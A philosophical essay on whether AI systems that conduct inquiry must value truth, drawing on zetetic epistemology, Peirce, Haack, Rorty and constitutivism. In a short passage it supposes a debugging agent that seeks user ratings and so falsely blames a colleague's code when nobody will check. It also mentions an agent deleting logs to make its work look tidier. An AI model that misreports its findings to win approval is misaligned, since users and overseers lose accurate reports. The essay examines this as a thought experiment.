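# Whether AI systems that inquire must value truth

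## What would it mean for inquiry to require valuing truth?

Inquiry is activity directed at answering a question, such as hunting for lost keys or running a clinical trial. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical literature, traces discussion of it from Plato's dialogues through the ancient sceptics to the American pragmatists. But epistemologists, who study knowledge, have mostly written about belief, justification and knowledge itself. The study of inquiry, the activity that leads to them, became a busy field of its own only in roughly the last decade. The field is called zetetic epistemology, from a Greek word that means roughly "proceeding by inquiry", according to Arianna Falbo's *The Zetetic*.

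Some philosophers hold that inquiry has built-in norms, including one about truth, so that nothing counts as inquiring unless it values truth. AI systems now spend hours at a time looking for the causes of software faults or the proofs of theorems. If that is inquiry, and if the philosophers are right, we could conclude without testing these systems that they value truth. The significance of that conclusion depends on what "values truth" means and on how a norm can be built into an activity.

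### Inquiry, at home and in a machine

In *Norms of Inquiry*, Eliran Haziza defines inquiry as the pursuit of an answer to a question. If someone has lost her keys and asks where they are, "in the drawer" is a complete answer, whether or not it is true. "In the drawer or the backpack" is a partial answer, because it rules some places out. She settles the question once she has a complete answer, though philosophers disagree about whether having an answer requires belief, knowledge, or perhaps understanding.

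Haziza adds that the inquirer must have an inquiring attitude towards the question, such as curiosity, wondering or an intention to find out, and must act on it. Someone who wonders whether there is beer in the fridge but doesn't look or ask anyone is not inquiring, and neither is someone who opens the fridge only to exercise their arm.

Suppose an engineer has a program that crashes every night and asks an AI agent to find out why. The agent is a large language model (LLM) with tools for reading files and running commands. An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict text, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions. The agent reads the error log and guesses that the program runs out of memory. It runs the program with a memory monitor, finds memory use steady and drops the guess. After more tests, it reports that the program crashes whenever a customer's record lacks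 a date of birth.

The agent's search has all the outward parts of the key hunt: a question, a partial answer (not memory), a complete answer, and steps that lead from one to the other. It is an open question whether anything in the agent plays the role of the inquiring attitude. A script that replayed the same commands from a recording would perform the same steps without looking for anything, much like the person exercising an arm at the fridge. Haziza's account doesn't require curiosity, since an intention to find out is enough, but whether an LLM agent intends anything is disputed.

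### Norms, habits and the rules of games

In *Constitutive Rules*, Indrek Reiland describes a norm as something general that people can follow or break, and that makes a type of action required, prohibited or permissible. Telling your children that they may take the car every weekend night creates a norm, whereas telling them that they may take it tonight is a one-time permission. Some norms, such as the one against murder, do not seem to depend on anyone's decision. Others hold only where an authority has enacted them or a community accepts them. New York City, for example, bans right turns on red, but Los Angeles does not.

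A norm is different from a regularity in behaviour. Most chess players open by advancing a central pawn. Opening with a pawn at the edge of the board is unusual and probably unwise, but it breaks no rule. Moving that pawn sideways does break a rule, and would still break it if half the players did the same.

Searle's *Constitutive Rules* restates a distinction he made famous in the 1960s between regulative rules, which govern behaviour that already exists, and constitutive rules, which make new behaviour possible. Table manners are regulative, because people would eat without them. Nobody could castle (move the king and rook together) without the constitutive rules of chess; they could only move pieces of wood around. A constitutive norm applies to an activity or state because of what that activity or state is.

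It is less clear what happens when someone breaks a constitutive norm. Manuel García-Carpintero's *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds* separates two views. Some philosophers treat the rule as a condition on taking part in the activity at all, so a player who knowingly makes an illegal move has stopped playing chess. Others, including Timothy Williamson, treat it as a demand on whoever is playing, so the cheat is still playing chess, but wrongly.

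García-Carpintero sides with Williamson, and his examples are hard to dismiss. The pitcher Gaylord Perry is in the baseball Hall of Fame although he is widely known to have thrown illegal spitballs throughout his career, and it would be odd to conclude that he and his teammates never played baseball. Even in chess, under one American set of rules, an illegal move stands and the game goes on if the players discover the move more than ten moves later.

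Applied to inquiry, this means "inquirers must value truth" can be read in two ways. It may mean that anything that does not value truth is not inquiring. Or it may mean that anything that inquires without valuing truth is inquiring badly, in which case knowing that something inquires tells us only that it ought to value truth, not whether it does. Reiland's own proposal falls somewhere between. He holds that to play a game is to perform ordinary actions while accepting its rules as in force, and that accepting them includes being disposed to judge one's own and other people's actions by them. On this view, a player can break a rule and still be playing, but a creature with no tendency to judge anything by the rules is not playing.

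Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, uses the term "zetetic norms" for norms that govern how to inquire. One of her cases, retold by Falbo, shows how they differ from norms on belief. Flavio, a waiter at a wedding, starts counting heads to find out how many portions of tiramisu the guests need, but he keeps getting distracted. He notices which song the DJ is playing, that someone has not finished the eggplant, and that the man at table 13 has an enormous moustache. Each of these beliefs rests on excellent evidence, so Flavio does nothing wrong as a believer, but he inquires badly because he violates a norm that Friedman formulates roughly as follows: if you want to figure out the answer to a question, take the means necessary to figure it out.

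That norm is conditional. It applies to people who already want an answer and leaves open whether anyone has to want one. Other philosophers look for something in inquiry that doesn't depend on what the inquirer wants. Christoph Kelp, for instance, holds that knowledge is the built-in aim of inquiry, as checkmate is the aim of chess. Falbo points out that an activity's aim does not by itself determine what kind of norm governs it. Brushing one's teeth, for example, aims at oral hygiene, but nobody supposes that oral hygiene has its own kind of normativity.

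### Three readings of "values truth"

On the weakest reading, truth is a standard. Inquiry succeeds, or its answer is correct, only if it reaches the truth, whatever the inquirer cares about. The engineer can apply this standard to the agent's report by checking the records with no date of birth, without forming an opinion about what goes on inside the agent.

Truth can also be a regulator, meaning that evidence of what is true has to govern the inquirer's answers. The agent dropped its guess about memory because the monitor showed steady use; it would have kept the guess if memory use had climbed until the crash. A lucky guess can meet the standard without this regulation, while careful work on a corrupted log can be well regulated and still reach a wrong answer.

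On the most demanding reading, the inquirer must want the truth, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

Philosophers have asked a similar question about belief. Believing, assuming and imagining something all involve regarding it as true in some way, and Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, ask what sets belief apart. They answer that to think of an attitude as a belief is to think of it as regulated for truth and to hold it to the standard of being correct if and only if it is true. Neither condition includes a desire for truth. The slogan that belief "aims at truth" is less specific. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, some philosophers take the aim to be a purpose that believers have, some a function that beliefs have (as hearts have the function of pumping blood), and some a norm that governs how people form and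 revise beliefs. Other philosophers deny that belief aims at truth in any substantial sense.

A simple search program shows how much the readings differ. If version 1 of a piece of software ran properly and version 1,000 crashes, the program can find the version that introduced the fault by testing version 500, keeping whichever half of the history must contain the change, testing the middle of that half, and so on. This takes about ten tests. Suppose the program returns "version 613". That answer is correct only if the fault came in with version 613, so truth is the standard for it, and if the tests are reliable the program always meets that standard. Evidence also regulates the answer, since a different test result would have sent the search elsewhere. None of this requires supposing that the program, which is about a dozen lines of code, wants the truth or anything else.

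The example shows that a system can give correct answers, and give them because of the evidence, without having any motive. It does not refute the view that inquirers need truth as a motive, because a defender can reply that the programmer who runs the routine is inquiring and the routine is not. Haziza's demand for an inquiring attitude supports this reply.

For some purposes, it may be enough for an AI system to reason well, whether or not it values truth. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), which proposes explicit norms for how AI systems should reason, argues that systems serve collective inquiry better when they lay out their reasoning and express calibrated uncertainty (they are right about 80% of the time when they claim 80% confidence). The paper argues that this holds whatever anyone concludes about the systems' inner lives.

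### Valuing something, and valuing it as a means

An evaluative disposition is a stable tendency to favour, pursue, protect or avoid something across situations. To say that an agent is disposed to favour truth is to claim something about how it would act in different situations, just as calling a glass fragile is a claim about what would happen if someone dropped it, even if it never breaks. One honest bug report is therefore weak evidence of the disposition. Stronger evidence would be that the agent reruns a test whose result looks suspiciously convenient and leaves the logs intact when deleting them would make its work look tidier, and that it does both when nobody is going to check.

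It also matters why something values truth. Flavio wants the right number of guests because he wants the right number of desserts. If he learned that the kitchen had made far too many, he would stop counting, because he would lose nothing by it. He values the truth about the number as a means, which is to say only while it serves some further end. If he valued it for its own sake, he would still care about it when it served no other purpose.

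One debugging agent might seek true diagnoses for their own sake, while another seeks them because users rate them highly. Normally nobody could tell the two apart, since users try the suggested fix and see whether the crash comes back. But if a user is sure that the fault lies in a colleague's code and will never check, the agent that works for ratings has a reason to blame the colleague. Both agents value truth in the sense of having it as a motive, but they can behave differently in the kind of case that would worry the engineer.

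Whether inquirers must value truth is a separate question from whether truth is valuable. *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, a paper on where norms of belief get their authority, rejects the idea that every true belief has objective value in itself, and gives the example of a true belief about the length of a dust bunny on the floor last Tuesday. Someone could accept that verdict and still hold that inquirers must value the truth about whatever they are inquiring into, because that is a claim about what inquirers are like.

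### The argument in four steps

The reasoning from inquiry to the values of an AI system runs as follows:

1. Whatever inquires values truth.
2. This AI system inquires.
3. So this AI system values truth.
4. So its evaluative dispositions are thus and so: it will seek out good evidence, say, or refuse to deceive people.

*ASI motives and the ontonormative goods*, a May 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument to the one above but starts from intelligence rather than inquiry. It concerns artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. The post says, "Certainly something intelligent needs to value the true". Its reason is that a system has to sense the world accurately if its actions are to fit its purposes. The post then moves on to beauty and goodness, though its author grants that the reasoning is not deductive and promises no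 good outcome for humans. One commenter asked why truth should count as a foundational value and not just as a useful means to almost any goal. The author replied that one could put the argument in those terms too.

Step 1 belongs to the philosophy of inquiry. Disputes about it concern what inquiry is, what it aims at, and whether a norm that comes with an activity binds someone who does not care about it. Constitutivists hold that it does, while David Enoch questions this with his "shmagency" objection. Tests on AI systems have little bearing on these disputes.

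Step 2 is a dispute about ascription, which means attributing a state such as a belief or a value to a system, and here facts about how the systems work do matter. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) applies zetetic norms to AI. These norms cover when to investigate, when the evidence is enough to close a question and when to suspend judgement. The paper then argues that systems built on optimization cannot respond to norms at all. The Cosmos Institute's *AI doesn’t seek truth, people do* rejects the step on other grounds. It denies that giving an answer, right or wrong, makes a system truth-seeking, because each person has to search for truth themselves, in argument with others. Step 2 is also harder to establish if step 1 makes a desire for truth part of inquiry, because one must then show that a system has that desire before calling it an inquirer.

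Step 3 follows logically from the earlier steps, provided that "values truth" means the same thing in each. A reader can easily shift between meanings. They may accept step 1 because inquiry obviously fails when it ends in falsehood, which treats truth as a standard, and then take step 3 to mean that the system wants the truth. The meaning also shifts if step 1 means only that inquirers ought to value truth, but step 3 is taken to mean that the system does value it.

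Step 4 raises two questions. Experimenters can observe what a system does when truth conflicts with another goal. Theorists disagree about whether valuing truth brings other values with it. The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a reason not to assume that it does. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, illustrates it with an alien who credibly offers a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip that humans make. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips. They would want accurate beliefs about wire and steel presses for the sake of making paperclips.

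## Must an inquirer care about truth?

Some philosophers defend step 1, the claim that whatever inquires values truth, in its most demanding sense, that an inquirer must want the truth. They usually cite Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), an American philosopher and chemist who helped found pragmatism. In 1898 he set out what he called the first, and in one sense the only, rule of reason: "in order to learn you must desire to learn" (quoted in Quotewise, a collection of quotations). Learners must also not be satisfied with what they are already inclined to think. Pelkey, in *Emptiness and desire in the first rule of logic*, finds a necessary link between emptiness and desire in the rule, since a learner has to lack something and want it.

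### Genuine and sham inquiry

Peirce sometimes asked for more than a desire to learn. The philosopher Susan Haack (1995) quotes his remark that nobody can reason well without intellectual honesty and "a real love of truth".

Peirce's account of what happens without it helps explain why he asks so much. In a passage in the Lyceum Institute's *C.S. Peirce on “Sham Reasoning”* (2024), he describes people who have grown wary of reasoning about how to live. They commit to a method of reasoning only after checking that they like where it will lead, so "it is the conclusion which determines what the reasoning shall be". Peirce calls this sham reasoning. He has some sympathy for it in matters of conduct, since morality requires self-control, but he thinks it is ruinous in science, where people have to commit themselves to experiment before they know what it will show. He also predicts social harm,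 as people come to see reasoning as decoration, hire a specialist when they need a complicated piece of it, and end up calling true whatever they are fighting for.

Haack turned this into an account of what inquiry is. In an essay in *Partisan Review* (1997), she calls it a tautology that genuine inquiry aims at the truth, and she distinguishes it from pseudo-inquiry by its motive. A genuine inquirer wants the true answer to a question, whatever that answer turns out to be. A sham reasoner wants to make a case for something he is already immovably committed to. A fake reasoner wants to get ahead by making a case for something, and does not care whether it is true. For example, three historians might write about whether a general ordered a massacre. The genuine inquirer wants to find out whether he did. The sham reasoner is the general's grandson, who defends him and will never believe he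 did it. The fake reasoner argues that the general is guilty because books accusing generals sell well.

Haack's argument is partly about results. The grandson has a motive to avoid looking closely at an incriminating telegram, to play down its importance and to explain it away. The first historian has a motive to look for such telegrams, to admit where her evidence is weakest and to acknowledge if someone else found the answer first. A desire for truth is therefore useful to inquiry, but this does not show that it is necessary. Haack grants that sham and fake reasoners may hit upon the truth, and with good evidence, because devotion to a cause or a wish for reputation can make people work hard. The grandson, for example, may search archives that nobody else would visit.

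The tautology also doesn't settle whether an inquirer must care about truth. Haack takes it from a dictionary that defines inquiry as a search for "truth, information or knowledge", and people search for things for many reasons. Someone looking for a lost dog to get the reward must want to find it but needn't care about dogs.

It is also unclear whether a pseudo-inquirer is failing to inquire or inquiring badly. García-Carpintero draws this distinction for people who break the rules of a game. The word "pseudo" suggests a failure to inquire, but Haack's remark that sham and fake reasoning tend to impede inquiry would fit inquiring badly just as well.

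### Peirce's own doubts

Peirce can be cited for this view, but he also wrote one of the best-known arguments against it. In an 1893 version of *The Fixation of Belief*, he describes doubt as an irritation and inquiry as the struggle to get rid of it. Inquiry begins when doubt begins and stops when doubt ends, so he concludes that its only object is to settle opinion. He says that a firm belief satisfies us entirely, whether it is true or false, even though we may imagine that we want a true one. At most, he argues, we seek a belief that we will think true, and this adds nothing because we think each of our beliefs is true.

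Wanting an answer that one will take to be true is different from wanting the truth. Suppose someone who has lost her keys could take a pill that would make her certain they were in the drawer. If she only wanted to stop wondering, the pill would work as well as a search. Most people would turn it down because they want to get into the house. Peirce is right that people can't tell their false beliefs from their true ones while they hold them, but it doesn't follow that they are indifferent to whether their beliefs are true.

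Peirce considers something close to the pill. A friend once begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Peirce sees no objection if a man can go through life avoiding whatever might change his opinions. But this rarely works, because the man meets people who disagree with him, it occurs to him that their opinions may be as good as his own, and his doubt returns. A state that imposes its doctrines by force can keep opinion settled for much longer, until changes in trade or war raise questions that its founders never answered. Peirce preferred the method of science, which settles opinion by facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks.

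In this account, people start by wanting relief from doubt, and they turn to evidence because other ways of getting it fail. Evidence can come to govern their answers without anyone loving truth. This supports the view that truth regulates inquiry but weakens the view that it motivates inquirers. The account is hard to reconcile with Peirce's later rule that learners should not be satisfied with what they are already inclined to think, unless the 1893 text describes how people are and the rule describes how they need to be to learn.

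### A built-in aim

Buckareff (2023), in *The Constitutive Aim of Inquiry*, offers a way to defend something like step 1 without requiring inquirers to have Peirce's virtues. He argues by analogy with belief and intentional action. Belief has truth as its built-in aim, so only what bears on whether a belief is true can count as a reason for holding it. Following J. David Velleman, he holds that intentional action also has a built-in aim, which is to make sense in light of the agent's own reasons. Someone who wants a pint of ale but knowingly walks to a café that serves only coffee and tea is moving about, but he isn't performing an intelligible action. Buckareff proposes that inquiry has an aim too, and that its norms follow from that aim.

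His candidate is understanding. He takes understanding to be factive, so a person who understands something must know truths about it. He illustrates why a true belief is not enough with the Haymarket affair, a bombing in Chicago in 1886. A student correctly guesses that it had something to do with a labour demonstration, but can't say why. Maria, a graduate student, sets out to learn about the background of Albert Parsons, one of the accused. A historian she recognises tells her that Parsons was descended from a prominent clergyman. She now knows something new, but she has barely started her inquiry, because she can't connect this fact with others to explain what kind of person Parsons was.

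Many inquiries are less ambitious than Maria's. Buckareff discusses Shusaku, who looks up an acquaintance's lost phone number and seems to want only the number. Buckareff replies that Shusaku wants the number in order to understand how to reach his acquaintance, but this is a very broad use of "understand". Similarly, he claims that people who look up when a pop singer was born are trying to understand something about the singer. That seems wrong about a quiz contestant who just wants the point.

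Even if Buckareff is right about the aim of inquiry, he doesn't require an inquirer to love truth. He says that genuine inquiry reflects a motive of pursuing understanding, but Maria needn't think of herself as pursuing it, as long as she is in fact doing so. He also sensibly allows that an inquirer can fall short of the aim if she takes some steps towards it. If Maria uses poor methods, she deserves criticism as an inquirer, but if she goes to the pub instead of the archive, or spends the whole day at the archive texting her friends, she is not inquiring at all.

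### What the norms of inquiry ask for

The norms that philosophers have recently proposed for inquiry mostly concern what an inquirer knows, and few of them mention what she wants.

According to the ignorance norm, one may inquire into a question only if one does not know the answer. Its defenders point to how odd it sounds to say "I know Mario collects coins, but does Mario collect coins?", an example from Falbo's *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*. Avery Archer's *The Aim of Inquiry* (2021) describes a stricter version that Friedman has defended, under which one should not inquire into a question if one already believes a complete answer to it. Peirce anticipated the idea when he wrote that the first condition of learning is "to know that we are ignorant".

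None of these involves a love of truth. Someone who doesn't know how many bricks are in the wall opposite, and has no interest in finding out, meets the ignorance norm. Some critics of the norm think that people may inquire into what they already know, as someone might when she goes back to check that she turned off the stove.

Other norms, which Haziza calls positive norms, require an inquirer to know something. Christopher Willard-Kyle defends the Knowledge Norm, under which one should inquire into a question only if one knows that it has a true answer. Dennis Whitcomb and Jared Millson defend a related rule, the Evoked Question Norm, under which wondering about a question is irrational unless one's knowledge "evokes" it, by guaranteeing that it has a true answer without settling which one. If you know that someone spilled the juice but not who, your knowledge evokes the question of who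 spilled it.

Both norms mention truth, but they require only knowledge about the question. An investigator who knows that someone spilled the juice complies with them, even if she is bored and would accept any culprit.

Falbo thinks these positive norms are too strict. In her example, Gertrude wonders why Bertrand Russell quit smoking. He never did, so her question has no true answer and both norms forbid her to pursue it. But if she has strong but misleading evidence that he quit, looking into the matter is a good way for her to discover her mistake.

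Falbo proposes a more permissive norm, Epistemic Improvement, on which inquiry into a question is permissible at a given time only if it is not rational then to be sure that inquiring will bring no epistemic improvement on that question. Improvement includes knowledge and understanding, but also greater confidence, a resolved confusion or the loss of a false belief. Gertrude's inquiry meets this norm as long as it isn't rational for her to be sure that she has nothing to gain. Falbo adds that inquirers need not consciously aim at improvement, and may never have heard the word "epistemic". The norm concerns what it is rational to expect from an inquiry, so a person could satisfy it whatever their reasons for inquiring.

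Friedman's Zetetic Instrumental Principle, which the waiter Flavio broke when he got distracted from his head count, is the only one of these principles that mentions a want, and it does so only as a condition. If someone wants to figure out a question, they ought to take the necessary means.

A defender of step 1 could fill the gap by adding that every inquirer wants to figure out the answer to her question. That is plausible, and it gives truth some role as a motive. If Flavio wants to figure out how many guests there are, and there are 140, believing there are 120 doesn't give him what he wants. In that thin sense, he wants the truth about the number of guests. But he wants it for one question, and it would be a large leap to infer that he values truth in general.

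Thorstad (2022), in *There are no epistemic norms of inquiry*, doubts that inquiry has distinctively epistemic norms. Philosophers have traditionally argued that only evidence can be a reason for belief. On this view, a desire to go to heaven cannot be a reason to believe in God, though it can be a reason to look for evidence that God exists. Thorstad argues that looking for evidence is an activity, and that people have ordinary practical reasons for activities. Someone may inquire about the weather because she is curious or because she is planning a picnic. Whether she should check the forecast depends on how much the picnic matters and what else she could be doing. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, likewise argues that the norms of inquiry are most plausibly practical.

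If they are right, the reasons for finding out the truth about tomorrow's weather come from the picnic, or whatever else the inquirer cares about, and not from the nature of inquiry. Buckareff could still hold that inquiry has a built-in aim, since Thorstad is arguing about what people ought to do and explicitly sets aside the aim of inquiry. But Buckareff would then have to explain how this aim gives inquirers reasons that their other goals do not.

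### Can truth be a goal?

Richard Rorty rejected the idea that inquiry aims at truth. His 1995 essay *Is Truth a Goal of Inquiry?* (Rorty 2010) begins with the pragmatist maxim that if something makes no difference to practice, it should make no difference to philosophy. Suppose an engineer doubts her belief that a valve is leaking. She can resolve the doubt only by looking for reasons for and against the belief, for instance by testing the pressure. She cannot take a further step and compare the belief with the truth. An engineer seeking the truth will therefore run the same tests as one seeking the best-justified answer, and Rorty concludes that the difference between the two goals should not matter to philosophy.

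The essay discusses a dispute between Donald Davidson and Crispin Wright. Like Rorty, Davidson denied that truth is a goal, arguing that we can't see it in advance and can't recognise it when we have reached it. Denying that truth is a goal does not make it the same as justification. As Knowles (2026) explains, Rorty thought attempts to reduce truth to justification or usefulness were futile. Rorty denied only that truth is a norm or goal of inquiry.

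Huw Price replied that a norm of truth makes a huge difference to how people behave, a claim he revisits in Price (2026). His argument is about disagreement. Suppose two doctors have seen different test results for the same patient, and one is justified in diagnosing measles and the other in diagnosing rubella. If justification were all that counted, neither doctor would have done anything wrong, and they could let the disagreement stand. In practice, each thinks at least one of them must be mistaken, so they compare results.

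The distinction between justification and truth can also matter to someone who is alone. A hiker has good grounds for believing that a mushroom is edible, but she doesn't eat it, because the belief might still be false and the mushroom could damage her liver. She wants more justification because justified beliefs can be false. Rorty could say that she is merely asking for more justification because the stakes are high, which is a fair description of what she does but leaves out this reason.

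In *Engel vs. Rorty on Truth*, Olsson uses a general theory of rational goal-setting to challenge the denial that truth is a goal. People commonly pursue goals that they cannot confirm they have reached. A surgeon may try to remove every cancerous cell although no scan could establish that none is left, and this may make her more careful than she would be if she aimed only at a clean scan. Olsson also discusses Pascal Engel, who doubts that truth is a goal but thinks that it has a distinct conceptual role in thought and everyday life. Engel's position allows truth to be a standard. For example, a navigator's estimate of her ship's position is right or wrong even if she never finds out which.

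These replies make it reasonable to say that people can aim at truth, but they do not establish that all inquirers do. Philosophers who think inquiry has an aim also disagree about what it is. Kelp proposes knowledge and Buckareff proposes understanding, both of which include truth. Archer argues for a weaker aim, improving one's epistemic standing on the question. Friedman, in *The aim of inquiry?* (2024), questions whether inquiry has a constitutive aim at all. Wilhelm (2023), in *Constitution, Evidence, and an Argument for Realism*, raises concerns about the narrower claim that science by its nature aims at knowledge.

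Archer's view challenges even the weakest reading of step 1. If an inquiry achieves its aim by improving one's standing, it can succeed without reaching a true answer. Gertrude's inquiry goes well when she discovers that Russell never quit, although she has no answer to the question she asked. A defender of truth as a standard should therefore hold that an answer is correct only if it is true, but allow that an inquiry may be worthwhile without producing an answer.

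### Evidence without the value of truth

In *Anything but the truth*, Joseph Bjelde (2020) argues that truth is not a fundamental epistemic value, by which he means a value that figures in the best explanation of why some things are good or bad. He therefore rejects veritism, the view held by many epistemologists that truth is the only fundamental epistemic value. Suppose a juror is justified in believing that a defendant is guilty. A veritist might explain this by saying that her belief is likely to be true, whereas Bjelde's explanation is that her evidence supports the belief.

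Bjelde then argues that the explanation from evidence is never worse than the veritist one. When the two agree about which beliefs are justified, they do equally well, and when they disagree, he thinks the explanation from evidence usually does better. Suppose a juror has a hunch that happens to be likely to be true, but she has no evidence for it. The simple veritist explanation counts her belief as justified, but many people would not. Bjelde accepts that truth might best explain why we have some reason to want true beliefs, but he denies that this is an epistemic evaluation.

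The obvious reply is to ask why following evidence is good. Gélineau (2025), in *The true, the good and the justified*, defends the traditional answer that a belief is justified if the person formed it in a way that tends to lead to truth. Unlike wishful thinking, careful attention to evidence tends to produce true beliefs. Bjelde can answer the charge that veritism is more fundamental by treating support by evidence as the basic value and using it to explain other norms, including norms about what to investigate. He admits that his argument will mainly persuade people who already use evidence to distinguish what is epistemic from what isn't.

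Gélineau defends the importance of truth, but he thinks its value explains only some epistemic norms. He attributes others to the good functioning of the mechanisms by which we form and revise beliefs. On his view, a thinker can be subject to these other norms whether or not truth is valuable.

None of this establishes what inquirers want. A juror might care deeply about truth, or not at all, whether or not Bjelde is right about what justifies her belief. To test whether inquirers must care about truth, we have to look at people who inquire for other reasons.

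### A detective, a scientist and an advocate

Suppose a private detective charges a flat fee for each case she solves. When a client's necklace disappears, she suspects the cook until she finds a pawn ticket signed by the nephew, and she then traces the necklace to a dealer. Truth is the standard for her answer, since it is correct only if the nephew took the necklace. Evidence regulates her answer, since the ticket changed her mind. She is also motivated to find the truth as a means of getting paid, because a wrong answer would not recover the necklace.

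The detective doesn't fit neatly into Haack's scheme. She has no conclusion to defend, so she is neither a sham reasoner nor a fake one. But she would not pursue the truth if it stopped paying, whereas Haack's genuine inquirer wants it whether or not it makes him rich. It would be strange to say she isn't inquiring, so her case is good evidence that inquirers need not want truth for its own sake.

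A different contract would remove even her instrumental motive. Suppose an insurer pays her for each file she closes with a named culprit and never checks whether the name is right. She would now lose nothing by blaming the cook. If she still follows the pawn ticket out of professional habit, evidence governs her answer even though she has no further goal that requires the answer to be true. A defender of truth as a motive could say that this habit is itself a way of caring about truth, but the defender would then be requiring only that truth be a regulator.

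The scientist is testing whether a cheap drug prevents migraines. She wants to be famous, and a positive result would achieve that. The drug either works or it doesn't, so truth is the standard for her answer whatever she hopes for. If rival laboratories are going to repeat the trial, a false positive would ruin her reputation, so her ambition gives her a reason to want the right answer. As long as she then follows the evidence, she meets all three readings, valuing truth as a means to fame.

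If nobody is going to repeat a drug trial, an ambitious researcher has a motive to report a positive result regardless of the evidence. Evidence may still regulate the answer if she doesn't know which patients received the drug until the results are in, and if a statistician carries out an analysis they agreed on beforehand. These procedures commit her to the experiment before she knows what it will show, as Peirce thought scientists should be, but don't require her to share his love of truth. If she drops inconvenient patients from the analysis, evidence no longer regulates the answer, and she becomes one of Haack's fake reasoners.

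The advocate works for a factory owner and must argue that the factory did not poison a river. No evidence will change the conclusion she argues for, so evidence does not regulate it, and her job gives her no reason to want the truth about the river. Truth is still the standard for what she asserts, because her statement is false if the factory poisoned the river, but she can succeed as an advocate by winning with a false conclusion. On this question she is doing what Peirce called sham reasoning, even if she privately suspects that her client is guilty and so lacks the immovable commitment of Haack's sham reasoner.

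Yet preparing the case takes a lot of real inquiry. The advocate needs to know whether farms upstream used the same chemical, what the other side's expert has published, and whether anyone kept the old water samples. A comforting but false answer could lose her the case, so she follows the evidence on these questions and wants the truth as a means to winning. She therefore satisfies all three readings. But someone who watched her check and recheck the expert's publications would learn very little about whether she wanted to know who poisoned the river.

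## Does a constitutive norm bind something that does not care about it?

The factory owner's advocate checks her facts carefully without wanting to know who poisoned the river. A defender of step 1 might reply that what she wants doesn't matter, because the norms of inquiry bind anyone who inquires. Some norms do seem to bind people who don't care about them. A thief who doesn't care about property, for example, has still done wrong. The rules of chess are different, since someone who dislikes them can play draughts instead.

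The norm against theft binds even people who don't care about it, and constitutivists think that some constitutive norms do too. Philosophers have developed this view mainly for belief and for agency, the capacity to act for reasons. A constitutivist about inquiry can draw on both accounts.

### Belief and its standard

Bernard Williams claimed in 1970 that beliefs aim at truth. In *Constitutivism about Epistemic Normativity*, Cowie and Greenberg (2018) note that he used this idea to explain why it is absurd to think "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining", even though the sentence could be true. Ralph Wedgwood takes aiming as a metaphor for the norm that a belief is correct if and only if it is true.

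Velleman once took the aim more literally, holding that a person believes that it is raining only if she regards it as true with the aim of doing so only if it is true. This would have made the norm easy to explain, because any goal brings a test of success with it, and a false belief would fail the believer's own test. But as Shah and Velleman point out, many beliefs don't come from pursuing a goal. Someone who hears rain on the roof simply comes to believe that it is raining. If "aim" is broadened to cover any mechanism that tracks the truth, such as hearing, the norm no longer follows, because how a mechanism regulates something doesn't determine how that thing ought to turn out. So they treat the standard of correctness as a separate part of the concept of belief.

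Defenders of truth as the standard for belief argue from what happens when people deliberate. If you ask yourself whether to believe that the last train has left, you will ask whether it has left, and the answer will settle what to believe. Shah (2003), in *How Truth Governs Belief*, stresses that you move from the first question to the second without reminding yourself that it is good to believe the truth. Assuming is different, because a detective can decide to assume that the butler is guilty, to see what would follow, without deciding whether he is.

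A simpler explanation would be that beliefs just are states that respond to evidence. Shah and Velleman reply that this explanation cannot also account for wishful thinking. Suppose a father believes, against the evidence, that his missing son is alive. If beliefs by nature responded only to evidence, his conviction would not be a belief. If evidence were one influence among several, he should be able to deliberately weigh it against the comfort of believing, which people don't seem able to do. Shah and Velleman conclude that the standard controls thinking in which a person uses the concept of belief, as when she asks herself what to believe, and that wishful thinking produces beliefs in other ways.

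Cowie and Greenberg deny that the norm can explain why people who deliberate attend only to the truth. It would if people always did what they took to be correct, but they don't. Someone can keep her money while judging that she ought to give it to charity. Defenders of the norm could make the weaker claim that rational people attend only to the truth. But then they no longer need the norm, because they could say that rational beliefs are the ones that respond only to evidence, and that the father's belief is real but irrational.

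The norm also fails to explain Williams's sentence about the rain. If the norm holds, anyone who accepts that sentence must also accept "it is correct to believe that it is raining, but I don't believe it". This resembles "I ought to give to charity, but I don't", which is an ordinary confession. Benjamin Wald also rejects Shah and Velleman's explanation of why people consider only the truth when deciding what to believe.

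These objections weaken the case for treating the standard as part of what belief is. They don't count against truth as a standard, since, as Cowie and Greenberg point out, someone can accept that beliefs are correct only when true without thinking that this is part of what belief is. And even if Shah and Velleman are right, their argument concerns thinkers who have the concept of belief. A dog that hears a car may believe that its owner is home. People can call that belief correct or incorrect, but the dog doesn't apply any standard to it.

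The standard is also hard to turn into an instruction. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, reviews several attempts. "Believe whatever is true" would require people to be omniscient. Daniel Whiting suggests that you may believe something if and only if it is true, which forbids false beliefs without demanding every true one. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss object that nobody could follow such a norm. To find out whether it permits you to believe that the train has left, you would first have to form a view on whether the train has left. Papineau answers that the norm can guide people indirectly, through advice such as consulting experts or considering the alternatives. This is advice about how to inquire, so perhaps a norm of belief can guide people only through norms of inquiry.

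### Korsgaard and the shmagent

Christine Korsgaard makes a parallel claim about agency. In her view, to act is to constitute oneself as an agent, and a person can do this only under two principles she takes from Kant, which are to take the means to one's ends and to act only in ways that could be made into a universal law. She calls agency our "plight" because even doing nothing is a choice, so nobody can avoid the principles by declining to act. Whether anything like morality follows from agency is disputed, but this section needs only her account of where the authority of such principles comes from.

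Enoch (2006) objects to Korsgaard's view while granting her account of what agency involves. He imagines a "shmagent", a being very similar to an agent but without the feature that gives rise to the norms, who asks why he should be an agent. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, explains the problem with a game of chess in a building about to collapse. Advancing the rook may still be the correct move, but the player ought to get out. The correct move matters to her only if she has some reason to be playing. Enoch argues that the norms of agency likewise matter to someone only if she has a reason to be an agent, and that constitutivists can't supply this reason because they want to derive all reasons from agency.

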